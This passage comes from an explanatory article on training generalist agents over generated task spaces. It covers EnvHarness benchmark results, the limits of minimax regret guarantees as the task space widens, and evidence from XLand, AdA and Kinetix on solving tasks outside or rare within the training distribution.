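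On four other benchmarks, covering web browsing, programming and office work, skills from EnvHarness beat skills from the original tasks by about 2 to 3 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the gain was 2.7 points with a standard error of about 2.2, and the agents needed 9.8% fewer steps. In a larger run with 300 environments from each source, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 54.8% with EnvHarness, 52.1% with original tasks and 50.4% with newly generated ones. The newly generated environments gave the smallest gain, at least with that generator.

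Keeping the original checker avoids most problems with wrong rewards, but it limits how far the method can widen Θ. EnvHarness can hide the mug or add a second chore, but it can't set a goal that no existing checker can verify.

### What a wider space does to the guarantee

Widening Θ can also weaken the minimax regret guarantee. Adding levels can raise a policy's maximum regret but cannot lower it, so the same is true of the lowest maximum regret that any policy can achieve.

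In a space of all programs, this value is so high that it guarantees almost nothing. The space includes versions of the 64-lever guessing game with any number of options. If one of n identical buttons gives a reward of 1, the others give 0 and the agent may press only once, its regret is at least 1 − 1/n for some position of the rewarded button. With 1,000 buttons, that is 0.999. If returns run from 0 to 1, an agent can satisfy minimax regret over the whole space and still fail 999 times in 1,000 on ordinary, solvable mazes.

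An agent with a memory can improve if it gets several attempts. If it tries the n buttons in random order and keeps pressing the right one once it finds it, it succeeds on attempt k with probability k/n. With ten buttons, its success rate is 10% on the first attempt, 50% on the fifth and 100% on the tenth. Training can teach an agent to search and remember in this way, even though it can't teach the agent which button is right.

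The strongest argument for wide spaces is that an agent that has practised on enough different tasks may learn how to adapt, and that ability could work on tasks nobody generated. OpenAI's robot hand adjusted in a similar way when one of its joints froze, a fault not among its training variations.

### Evidence from tasks that training never produced

The Adaptive Agents Team measured the effect of breadth by training agents on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. Agents of the same size scored higher with the larger pool, especially on the tasks where they did worst, and larger networks benefited more. However, the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the experiment shows only that variety helps on unseen tasks inside Θ.

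There is much less evidence from outside Θ. Stooke and colleagues placed their XLand agent in a world where it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp. The training generator could not produce such a world. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. They report only this one episode, with no success rate, and acknowledge that the agent may simply throw objects when it has found nothing better to do.

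Kinetix has a similar case inside its training space. In one level, a car must first back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the target. The agent trained on random scenes reached it in about 5% of attempts without having seen the level, and did so reliably after a little extra training. Matthews and colleagues stress that broad training helped in this way on only 2 of the 74 levels.

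One of AdA's 30 hand-written tasks requires using one object as a tool to move another. Human players solved it, but AdA did not. XLand can express the task, but the Adaptive Agents Team notes that such situations are extremely rare in that space. AdA's pool of 25 billion tasks was at most one in 4 × 10^29 of the space, so an agent can easily finish training without enough practice at something Θ contains.
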